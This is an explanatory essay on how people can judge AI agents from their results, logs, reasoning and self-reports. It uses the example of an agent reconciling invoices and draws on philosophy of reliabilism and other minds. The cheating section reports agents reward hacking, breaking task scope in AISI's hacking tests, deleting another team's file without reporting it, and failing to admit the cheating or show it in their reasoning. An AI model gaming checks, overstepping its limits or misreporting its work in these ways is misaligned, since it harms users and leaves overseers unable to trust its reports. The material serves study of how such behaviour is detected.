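# Judging AI agents by their actions or by their reasoning

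## What someone who delegates to an AI agent can see

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Someone describes a job, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and the person receives a finished result without having watched the work. The person's grounds for relying on that result might be the agent's past results, the record of what it did, the reasoning it wrote down along the way, or measurements from inside the model's network. People have long had to decide whether to rely on employees, experts and instruments too, but a computer can keep a far fuller record of an agent's work than anyone keeps of an accountant's. It is not obvious how much of that record explains why the agent did what it did.

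Suppose a company has an agent reconcile its invoices overnight at the end of the month. The agent compares the invoices with the bank statements and the company's ledger, matches what agrees and tries to account for what doesn't. In the morning, the finance manager finds a ledger that balances to the cent and a short note that every invoice matched and nothing remains open. Companies already delegate work like this. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes agents that match invoices between subsidiaries, clear open ledger items and prepare journal entries when a company closes its books, and it puts the reduction in manual matching for one of them at 80%.

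### Three claims about one ledger

The manager may want to rely on any of three claims: that this ledger is right, that future ledgers will be right, and that the agent balanced this one by acceptable means. The third claim is false if the agent forced the balance. A bookkeeper who cannot trace a difference of 412 euros can always do this by posting 412 euros to an account that nobody reads closely.

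The accuracy of one ledger doesn't establish whether the agent worked properly or will be accurate next month. An agent can force the books to balance and still reach the correct totals, because the missing 412 euros really was a bank charge that someone forgot to file. A careful agent can produce a wrong ledger if a supplier's invoice is wrong. An agent can also get the ledger right one month because that month's accounts were easy.

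*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. It scored both the balance sheet that each model reported and the one that followed from the model's own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct sheet about 47% of the time, but the sheet it reported was correct about 7% of the time. Someone who looked only at the reported sheet would have thought the bookkeeping much worse than it was. Checking only the accounts and amounts could have the opposite effect, because on one subset of the records, 52% of the entries that got both right cited the wrong documents. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind those of December 2026, so the scores are dated, but the distinction between a correct figure and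 a properly supported one still applies.

About a third of the *FinBalance* records contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total disagreed with its own lines. The correct response was to flag the contradiction and return no balance sheet. *FinBalance* also tested the effect of showing models where their reported sheet differed from their own entries and allowing one revision. This feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families, but it lowered smaller models' detection of the contradictions by 13 to 52 points.

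Which methods are acceptable depends on the job, and whoever delegates the job has to specify them. One reconciliation task in *OfficeTown* (2026), a project that tests agents on office work, requires the agent to explain the differences it could not resolve, identify the evidence needed before anyone makes an adjustment, and leave the original files unchanged. An agent could produce a balanced total without meeting any of these requirements.

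### Five kinds of evidence, and who has them

The *outcome* is what the agent hands back and whatever else it changed. Here, that means the ledger, the note, and any file or account it altered along the way.

The *action trace* is the record of the agent's tool calls and what each returned. It would show the agent opening a bank statement at 2:14, searching for an invoice number, finding nothing, and posting an entry. The accounting platform in *AccountAgent* (2026) logs every action, who took it, and when, and it doesn't let any single role both record and approve a transaction.

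*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces for itself before it acts or answers. *Self-report* is a model's answer when someone asks about its reasons or beliefs. The two are easy to confuse because both are prose about the work, but a self-report is addressed to someone else and usually comes afterwards. The morning note is an outcome because the agent delivered it. If the manager had asked for an explanation of how the books came to balance, the sentences that explain this are also self-report.

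*Activations* are the numbers computed inside the network while it runs. Researchers can record them and look for patterns associated with particular concepts or intentions. The product never shows them to the user.

Who can see these depends on their role. In the example, the *user* is the finance manager. The *deploying company* sells the accounting software and rents a model to run in it. The *developer* trained that model and usually runs it on its own servers. An *outside auditor* works for none of them and starts with whatever they provide.

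| Evidence | User | Deploying company | Developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | Usually, if it hosts the files | Only what passes through its servers | If the user or deploying company shares it |
| Action trace | As much as the product displays | Yes, in its own logs | Tool calls and results sent to the model | If the deploying company shares its logs |
| Written reasoning | Nothing, or a summary | Nothing, or a summary; the raw text if it runs an open-weight model | Yes | Only through whoever runs the model |
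| Self-report | Yes, by asking | Yes, by asking | Yes, by asking | With access to the agent and its transcript |
| Activations | No | Only if it runs an open-weight model | Yes, if it records them | Only through whoever runs the model |

Most users are in the top row. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, described this position in *what it feels like to work with mythos*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked the model for a map of travel times from various cities. It worked for several hours, had other AI models do research, and collected more than 2,200 flights along with rail schedules and road speeds. Mollick could look through a transcript of the session, but he thought the process was too long to be worth following, and the model had made hundreds of small judgement calls without showing him the details. "I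 no longer steer; I commission," he wrote. When he inspected the map, he noticed that many remote places, including Greenland, had estimated travel times where he had wanted researched ones. He knew to look there, but a finance manager with several thousand ledger lines may not know where to look.

### What developers show of the reasoning

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's 2026 guide for companies that build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A company can request a summary, which a different model writes, or receive an empty field. The empty field is the default on Claude Fable 5.2 and the other recent models, so a company that doesn't change the setting sees none of the reasoning, though it pays for all of it. On several of these models, a request to print the internal reasoning as part of the answer may be refused.

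The deploying company receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and can send it back with the next request so that the agent can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the encryption as a defence against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output. It adds that the reasoning can contain private information, which the encryption protects if a transcript leaks. The encryption also means that an auditor who obtains the complete transcript of the ledger job from the software company cannot read the reasoning in it.

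OpenAI's programming interface similarly does not return the reasoning text, according to its guide to models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. In an earlier version of the guide, *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered a summary to companies that requested one, in some cases only after they had verified their organisation. Google's documentation for apps built on Gemini 2.5 and 3 models describes "thought summaries" that are off by default, and the app's builder decides whether users see them. Google also directs builders to its testing studios to view what it calls the full thinking process while they refine their prompts, but this does not help the people who later use the app.

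Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models output their chain of thought in a separate channel that whoever runs the model can read. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also record its activations.

A finance manager who clicks on "show reasoning" in a typical product is reading, at best, one model's paraphrase of another model's text. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and perhaps they do. But "post the remainder to sundry expenses" is one short line in what may be tens of thousands of words, and a summariser could drop it simply by condensing the text. Whether the full reasoning reflected what drove the agent is a separate question.

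### Relying on an agent and trusting it

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey accounts on which trust is reliance plus some "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or a sense of responsibility. People who rely on a car are annoyed if it doesn't start on a cold morning, but it doesn't owe them an apology. When a physician they trust to act in their interest fails to do so, they may fairly feel betrayed and want an apology.

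It is disputed whether anyone can trust an AI agent in this fuller sense. Some philosophers think the idea is simply a mistake, because AI systems lack the motives that trust is about. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people trust these systems in something like the full sense anyway. They distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job reliably, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. On their account, moral trust is a judgement people make about a system. The system doesn't have to be benevolent for people to make that judgement, and they can trust it too much or too little.

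For the ledger, the manager can get most of what they need from reliance. The claims that this ledger is right and that future ones will be right are not about motive. The claim that the agent used acceptable means may seem to be, but the manager mainly needs the agent to have posted no entry without support. Whether it refrained out of something like honesty or because its training made such entries rare matters little, unless the two would lead to different conduct later, such as in a month when the difference in the ledger is large and nobody is likely to check. In that case the motive, or whatever in the network plays that role, matters because it bears on what the agent will do next. The manager can want to know about it without expecting goodwill from software.

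*Outcome-based trust* is reliance justified by how good an agent's results have been, and *process-based trust* is reliance justified by evidence about how the agent reaches its results. Although both terms use the word "trust", neither assumes anything beyond reliance. Durán and Pozzi describe a related dispute between advocates of transparency, who want to expose an algorithm's hidden workings, and computational reliabilists, who accept that the algorithm is opaque and look for signs of reliability such as technical robustness and a fit with established scientific practice. Their distinction doesn't exactly match the one between outcome and process, because an action trace is evidence about process but doesn't make the network any less opaque.

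### A test for evidence

An observation favours a hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Much of the evidence that people find reassuring does not meet this condition.

The fact that the ledger balances is evidence that it is right, because wrong ledgers often fail to balance. But it is also slight evidence that the agent forced the balance. An agent that forces the balance will deliver a balanced ledger every time, while one that refuses to will sometimes have to report a difference it could not explain. If an agent that doesn't force the balance still balances the books in four months out of five, a manager who initially saw a 4% chance of forcing should raise that to about 5% on seeing the balanced ledger.

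Next the manager asks for the log and finds it clean: every tool call looks like ordinary bookkeeping. Let F be the hypothesis that the agent forced the balance, now at 5%, and let L be the clean log. Suppose that an agent which forced the balance would leave a clean log with probability 0.6, because a bad entry can look just like a good one, and that an agent which did not would leave one with probability 0.95. The shortfall from 1 allows for the odd retry or misplaced file that makes innocent work look strange. Bayes' rule gives the probability of F once the log is in:

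$$P(F \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(L \mid F)\,P(F) + P(L \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.032$$

The probability that the suspicion is true falls from 5% to about 3.2%. The clean log is evidence against it, since a clean log is less likely if the suspicion is true (0.6) than if it is false (0.95), but those two probabilities are too close for the log to lower the suspicion much. How thoroughly someone read the log matters only to the extent that it changes them.

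An irregular log would have changed the manager's suspicion much more. On the same assumptions, the probability of an irregular log is 0.4 if the agent forced the balance and 0.05 if it did not, so finding one would raise the suspicion from 5% to about 30%. Asking for the log was therefore worthwhile, even though the clean log gave little reassurance.

The suspicion would fall to 1% only if agents that force the balance produced a clean log with a probability of about 0.18 instead of 0.6. Changing what the log has to contain might lower that probability, but rereading the same log won't. If the software ties every posted amount to a source document, and someone other than the agent approves each entry, an unsupported 412 euros would be harder to hide.

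The morning note is weaker evidence than the log. An agent that had forced the balance would very probably still report that everything matched, and so would an agent that had matched everything. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, the suspicion stays close to 3.2%. The manager cannot treat several reassuring items as independent evidence either. An agent that disguised the entry well enough to leave a clean log is also likely to have a plausible explanation for it, so once the log has come back clean, the explanation adds very little.

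## Trusting an agent because its results are good

### Results that anyone can check

Some results can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, whether the agent found the factors by a clever method, by trial and error or on a website.

Computer checking makes it possible to verify proofs that are far too long to check by hand. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. If an agent wrote the proof, it may have used guesswork or added misleading comments, but neither affects whether the kernel accepts it. People who rely on the proof are relying on the kernel, which is short enough for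 specialists to inspect.

Someone who knows the subject can skip a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted, but they still have to read the definitions, the final statement and the axioms. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that someone wrote with ordinary subtraction in mind may therefore be true in Lean for an uninteresting reason, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

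Few of the jobs people give agents are like this. Software can confirm that the debits in the finance manager's ledger equal the credits and that every line cites a document, but not that the goods on an invoice arrived or that a payment labelled "consulting" was for consulting. The manager could find out by phoning suppliers and going through the paperwork, but that would mean redoing much of the job. When a full check takes about as much work as the job itself, people check a sample and otherwise rely on the agent's track record.

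### Reliabilism

The best-known philosophical defence of trusting a source because of its track record is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes Goldman's account of such a process as one with a tendency "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. Most people couldn't explain a thermometer's electronics, but if a reliable one reads 19 degrees, they are justified in believing that the room is at that temperature.

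The philosopher Juan Durán has adapted this idea to computers, calling it computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand.

For Durán, an algorithm's reliability is its propensity to do well over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that nobody has run. Past success is one sign of reliability, but not the same thing. In an earlier version of the theory, Durán and Nico Formanek listed a history of successful and unsuccessful uses alongside verification and validation, robustness tests, and expert knowledge. Durán compares this to the way scientists come to rely on a microscope. They know the optics behind its construction, have trained observers, and belong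 to a community that can reject a bad observation.

Durán illustrates why a high score isn't enough with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán nevertheless concludes that nobody is justified in inferring from a person's face that they are a criminal, however well the network sorts these pictures.

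He adds that transparency would not have helped, because tracing which facial measurements led to the answer only restates the procedure whose worth is in question. That seems too quick, since a defender of transparency could reply, as he acknowledges in a footnote, that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. But his main point also applies to agents, because a success rate on a test measures only success at whatever the test's labels record.

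Schmidt and Blatt note that computational reliabilism is more demanding than Goldman's theory, because it requires people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. That requirement suits the finance manager's situation. If the agent is reliable but nobody has evidence of it, the manager's belief in the ledger may be justified under Goldman's theory, but the manager still has no good reason to sign the accounts.

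Schmidt and Blatt also raise two objections to the theory. First, the process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output. If a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process in one case and an unreliable one in the other. Second, "most of the time" doesn't set a usable threshold. The success rate that is good enough depends on how serious an error would be, and a police officer looking for a bomb needs a higher one than someone sorting holiday photographs. Because most users can't assess any of this themselves, Schmidt and Blatt think independent certification matters most to them.

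*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people already treat machine learning in a reliabilist way, usually without realising it. It also argues that in some high-stakes uses a reliable process still lacks moral justification, which has to come from human procedures around the model. If a model rejects someone's loan application, that person may be entitled to a reason, even if the model is nearly always right about who will default.

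### Which tasks does the success rate describe?

Suppose the agent has reconciled 1,000 ledgers and got 990 right. Tonight's ledger includes invoices in Swiss francs. Forty of the earlier ledgers contained foreign currency, and the agent got eight of those wrong. Five of the 40 were in Swiss francs, and it got all five right. The manager can truthfully put the agent's success rate at 99%, 80% or 100%, depending on which group of ledgers the manager uses.

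Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave it its best-known form in 1998. Under reliabilism, justification depends on how reliable a type of process is, but any piece of work belongs to many types, and the theory does not specify which type to use. If the type is too broad, the success rate averages over jobs that have little in common. If it is so narrow that it covers only tonight's ledger, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and every correct result counts as justified. The phrase "an appropriate range of cases", which Durán takes from the philosopher William Alston, leaves the same question open.

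Hans Reichenbach's advice on the parallel problem in statistics was to use the narrowest class that has reliable figures. Five Swiss-franc ledgers are too few, since an agent that failed one time in five would still get five in a row right about a third of the time. The 80% figure is therefore the best of the three for now. If all eight failures involved currencies that the bank rounds in an unusual way, and the franc isn't one of them, the manager can go back to a figure near 99%. Someone would have to examine the eight failures to find this out, because the success rate doesn't show what caused them.

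It is also unclear what an agent's record applies to, because the agent is a model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software, and any of these can change overnight. One model's record is some evidence about its successor, but nobody knows in advance how much.

### Does the agent have to be explainable?

Several philosophers have debated whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust may require explainability, but argues that those kinds are inappropriate for AI systems and that the appropriate kinds need only a sound inductive basis. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron, arguing that the case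 for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows.

Medicine offers some support for Baron. Doctors reasonably gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But human bodies hardly changed in that time, whereas an agent's tasks, tools and underlying model may all change within a few months. An explanation of how the agent reaches its results can help people judge whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones for its record to apply. Baron's position seems right for work that the agent has done many times, but when the work is unfamiliar, past results may not be a good guide, and such an explanation would be useful.

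In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) raises a different problem, about science. Koskinen starts from the common view that modern research depends on trust, since no member of a large team can check everything the others did. Scientists trust their colleagues in the fuller sense, because they count on them not to be fraudulent or careless and can hold them responsible if they are. This view also covers instruments, because some trustworthy person understands each instrument and answers for it. Koskinen argues that there is no such person for a deep neural network, because the computation is too fast and complex for anyone to grasp everything in it that bears on the result. Scientists who use one therefore depend on something that can't take responsibility, and no human can fully take responsibility for it either.

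In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), Uwe Peters argues that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too high. Peters points out that parents answer for the damage a three-year-old does without understanding the processes in the child's brain. Researchers are opaque too, even to themselves, and the reasons they give in their papers may be rationalisations of conclusions they reached another way. Scientists deal with this through external checks, such as training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results. Developers can apply similar checks to an AI system, and Peters thinks they take responsibility for it by designing, monitoring and controlling it to make it reliable. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies avoid responsibility for the opaque systems they build.

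In a rejoinder published the same year, Koskinen denied that developers can be epistemically responsible for an opaque system's processing and that explanatory tools can supply the public reasons science requires. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters maintained that both are possible and added that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in research without AI.

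The comparison with human researchers shows that opacity alone can't disqualify a source, but it is less clear that the checks on researchers carry over to AI agents. Peters concedes that researchers can bring their later conduct into line with their explanations, while AI systems need developers to do this from outside. Errors also spread differently, because two copies of one model mostly share the same blind spots, unlike two scientists who check each other's work.

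*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal Synthese, answers Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins. The paper argues that relying on such a system requires the system to be reliable, not trust in someone who understands it. Someone must have shown with compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context where it is used, and the people who tested it must deserve trust. Researchers can check AlphaFold2's predictions against structures determined by experiment. Few companies can check their ledgers in a similar way unless they pay someone to redo many of them.

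### How many clean tasks are enough?

Suppose somebody does redo them and finds no mistakes. Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim about an agent. Let *p* be the probability that it fails on a task, and assume that this is the same for every task and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it completes *n* tasks without failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

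$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company that closes its books once a month would need the following time to collect the evidence:

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one ledger a month |
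|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 years |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 250 years |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 years |

Even if a software company pooled the ledgers of its 1,000 customers, it would need 25 years to reach the bottom row, and it would replace the model many times before then.

The bound means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, though it is easy to misread that way. To get a probability about this particular agent, the manager needs a starting estimate, as with the clean log earlier. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would end up about 95% sure that it was below 1%, but hardly anyone starts with that estimate.

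One failure in 300 tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Getting it back to 1% takes roughly 470 tasks in total, with no second failure.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If a reviewer catches only half of the agent's errors, 300 tasks that look clean support an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate. If the reviewer checks only that the ledger balances, the 300 tasks support no bound on how often the agent forces the balance, because a forced balance always passes that check.

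Tasks are seldom independent, and this weakens the bound further. Suppose 300 ledgers come from 10 customers, 30 from each. If failure depends only on features of the customer, such as an odd chart of accounts, the agent has effectively had 10 trials, and the upper bound is 26%. If results for the same customer instead have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 ledgers are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound is around 4%. Copies of an agent also share weaknesses because they run the same model. If a bank changes the format of its statements, thousands of copies may misread them on the same night, whereas thousands of human bookkeepers would make different mistakes.

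The bound also covers only the kind of work that produced the record. If an agent has a bound of 1% but 5% of next year's jobs are of a new kind, it could fail at all of the new ones, and its overall failure rate could then be nearly 6%. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and there are formal limits on predicting behavior in new situations from behavior in old ones. If either applies, collecting more tasks of the old kind without a failure won't help much.

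### Passing the check without doing the job

Besides producing a wrong result, an agent can fail by producing one that passes the check but defeats the purpose of the job, as the bookkeeper does by posting 412 euros to an obscure account. AI researchers call this reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described models getting "impossibly high scores" by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. METR didn't attribute this to confusion about what users wanted, since the models disavowed such strategies when asked.

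*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a newer example, from a test by the safety firm Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

One remedy is to check more of the outcome. Programmers can hold back some of the tests that a program has to pass, so that an agent can't pass them all by writing the expected answers into its code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried this on programming problems, in an environment that made cheating easy. Held-back tests improved detection only minimally, whereas a language model acting as a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. An agent that makes an honest mistake in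 its code can also fail a held-back test, so failing one is not a clear sign of cheating.

### AISI's study of cheating

The most detailed figures on how often agents take forbidden shortcuts come from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government. AISI studied tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The model may hack only within a stated scope and set of rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope or broke a rule to take a shortcut to the goal. The label does not imply intent to deceive, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

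A correct flag is the same string whether or not the model cheated to get it, so AISI couldn't count cheating from the outcomes. Instead, it had another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and the actions, and mark any attempt to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified. It may still have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

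Five models did 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance would not easily produce the gap between the top and the bottom of the table in 475 runs, but it could easily produce the gaps between models from the same developer. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

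These are rates of attempts. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing results on what models can do, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results, though they note that this covers only the cheating they caught. In one test, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it had no legitimate solution, and the model kept trying until its attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems set off a security alert. A correct flag would have revealed the cheating because the task was impossible, but on an ordinary task a flag obtained the same way would have counted as a success.

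AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most "would not admit they had done anything wrong", which is easy to misread as a denial of the act. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* states more clearly that the models often admitted the act but did not call it wrong. AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. For someone trying to find out what happened, a model that reports having searched the web and believed this was allowed has disclosed the important fact, while a model that denies the search has concealed it.

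The written reasoning also often failed to show the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of the cases where it cheated. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

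Developers have released stronger models since July, and some of them cheat much less on the tests available. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tasks differ from AISI's, so the figures can't measure how much models improved between July and December. Repeating a scenario five times also doesn't provide five independent trials of how an agent behaves in new situations.

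Even the lowest of these rates adds up over many jobs. If each job carries an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in a hundred jobs is about 55%. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal shortcuts, and ordinary bookkeeping may offer fewer of them, but the manager can't determine the rate for bookkeeping just by seeing that the ledgers balance.

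## Inferring an agent's inner states from its conduct: the comparison with other minds

A manager with a human bookkeeper seldom relies on the ledgers alone. After watching the bookkeeper work for a few months, the manager has some idea of what the bookkeeper is like, perhaps slow with foreign currency but unlikely to hide a mistake. The manager forms this idea without being able to observe the bookkeeper's thoughts. If people can learn this much about a colleague from conduct, they might learn something similar about an AI agent, including what it would do in a month when nobody checks.

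Philosophers call the question of what justifies such inferences the problem of other minds. Much of the discussion is about sensations such as pain, and its recent extension to AI is mostly about consciousness, meaning whether a system feels anything at all. The finance manager instead needs to know about the agent's reasoning, beliefs and goals: whether it worked out that the missing 412 euros were a bank charge, whether it believed this, and whether it was aiming at correct books or only at books that balance. An agent might have all three, in the sense that matters for bookkeeping, without feeling anything, and being conscious doesn't prevent a bookkeeper from falsifying the accounts. The arguments about consciousness are still useful here because they also apply to beliefs and goals, though they are often stronger or weaker there.

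### The argument from analogy

The traditional solution starts from one's own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a version that John Stuart Mill published in 1865. Other people, Mill reasoned, have bodies like his and behave in ways that "in my own case I know by experience to be caused by feelings". Applied to the bookkeeper, the argument runs:

1. The manager knows from experience that thoughts and feelings cause the manager's own actions, such as adding up a column again because the total looks wrong.
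2. The bookkeeper acts in similar ways.
3. The bookkeeper has a similar body and brain.
4. So similar thoughts and feelings probably cause the bookkeeper's actions.

Bertrand Russell, who also used the argument, later stated the general rule behind it. If A proves to be the cause of B in every case people can check, then A is probably the cause of B in the cases they can't check too.

Critics object that the argument generalises from one case. Someone who opened a single box, found a watch in it and concluded that all similar boxes contain watches would be reasoning badly, and the manager has observed only one mind, their own. The usual defence, which A. J. Ayer gave, is that one mind provides innumerable instances of thoughts accompanying actions, in many different circumstances. Alec Hyslop thinks one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. The manager's brain states cause the manager's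 thoughts, and similar causes have similar effects, so similar brain states in the bookkeeper should cause similar thoughts. Hyslop warns against inferring similar causes from similar effects, because similar behaviour could have a different origin. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, argues that the objection misunderstands analogies, which can work well from a single instance, but accepts that the argument still has some difficulties.

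Another objection is that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Ayer pointed out that even telepathy wouldn't help, because if the manager felt the bookkeeper's headache, it would be the manager's own headache. Hyslop and Frank Jackson reply that nobody could refute the conclusion either, and they doubt that being unable to check it matters.

Norman Malcolm, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, denied that people could learn what "pain" means purely by attending to their own sensations, because they would have no way to tell using the word correctly from merely seeming to. In such a case, Wittgenstein wrote, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right," so the word "right" has no use. Malcolm held that behaviour is a criterion for applying words like "pain" and part of what gives them their meaning, rather than just a symptom from which people guess at a hidden cause. Philosophers have found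 it hard to say exactly what that relation is. Murray Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) takes a related position on AI. It discusses hypothetical AI agents that live alongside people and behave much as they do, and argues that there is no more to learn about such agents than what is publicly manifest. That includes how an agent behaves in many other situations, so one night's ledger would settle very little.

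An AI agent satisfies the premise about behaviour fairly well. It queries an odd amount, returns to the bank statement and writes a note that could pass for a bookkeeper's. But it doesn't satisfy the premise about construction. Its network is a very large set of numbers that computers multiply and add, and it has no body, childhood or evolutionary past like the manager's. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, say the comparison between trusting people and trusting AI is limited because people share an architecture and history with each other but not with AI. They still recommend judging AI systems much as people judge each other, partly because people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. They suggest asking a system for reasons, changing an assumption and looking for contradictions over time, but add that a system could pass all these checks while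 trying to deceive.

Hyslop's repair rests entirely on similar construction, so it makes the argument weaker for AI. Russell's rule doesn't help either, because there are already known cases of good bookkeeping without a bookkeeper's thoughts, such as a spreadsheet adding up a column correctly. The objection about checking has less force for an agent's beliefs and goals than for a person's headache, because researchers can rerun the same agent under changed conditions and record its activations, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper.

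### Minds as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter proposed in 1984 that people believe in other minds, as scientists believe in electrons, because they best explain what people observe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Pargetter considered three rival explanations of other people's behaviour, all of which seemed implausible: God might be working other people like puppets, Pargetter might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people's mental states might be entirely unlike his. The argument doesn't require others to resemble the person making it, so it can extend to animals that behave and think quite differently from people. Andrew Melnyk replied that outward behaviour isn't enough without some reference to one's own case, and that a complete answer may need several approaches.

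Pargetter's argument suits AI agents better than Mill's because it doesn't depend on the agent being built like us. Suppose the log shows searches for "412.00", then the supplier's name, then the bank's name, and the searches stop once a bank charge turns up. "It was looking for the 412 euros" explains this sequence simply, and it predicts that the agent would have kept searching if the third search had failed. But whether an explanation is the best one depends on its rivals, and humanlike behaviour in a language model has a rival explanation that nobody needs to consider for people.

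### Training on human text

Developers train language models to reproduce text that people wrote, which is full of descriptions of what people think, want and feel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a language model learned to talk about pain by imitating such text, whereas nobody supposes that an animal in pain learned its behavior by imitating others in pain.

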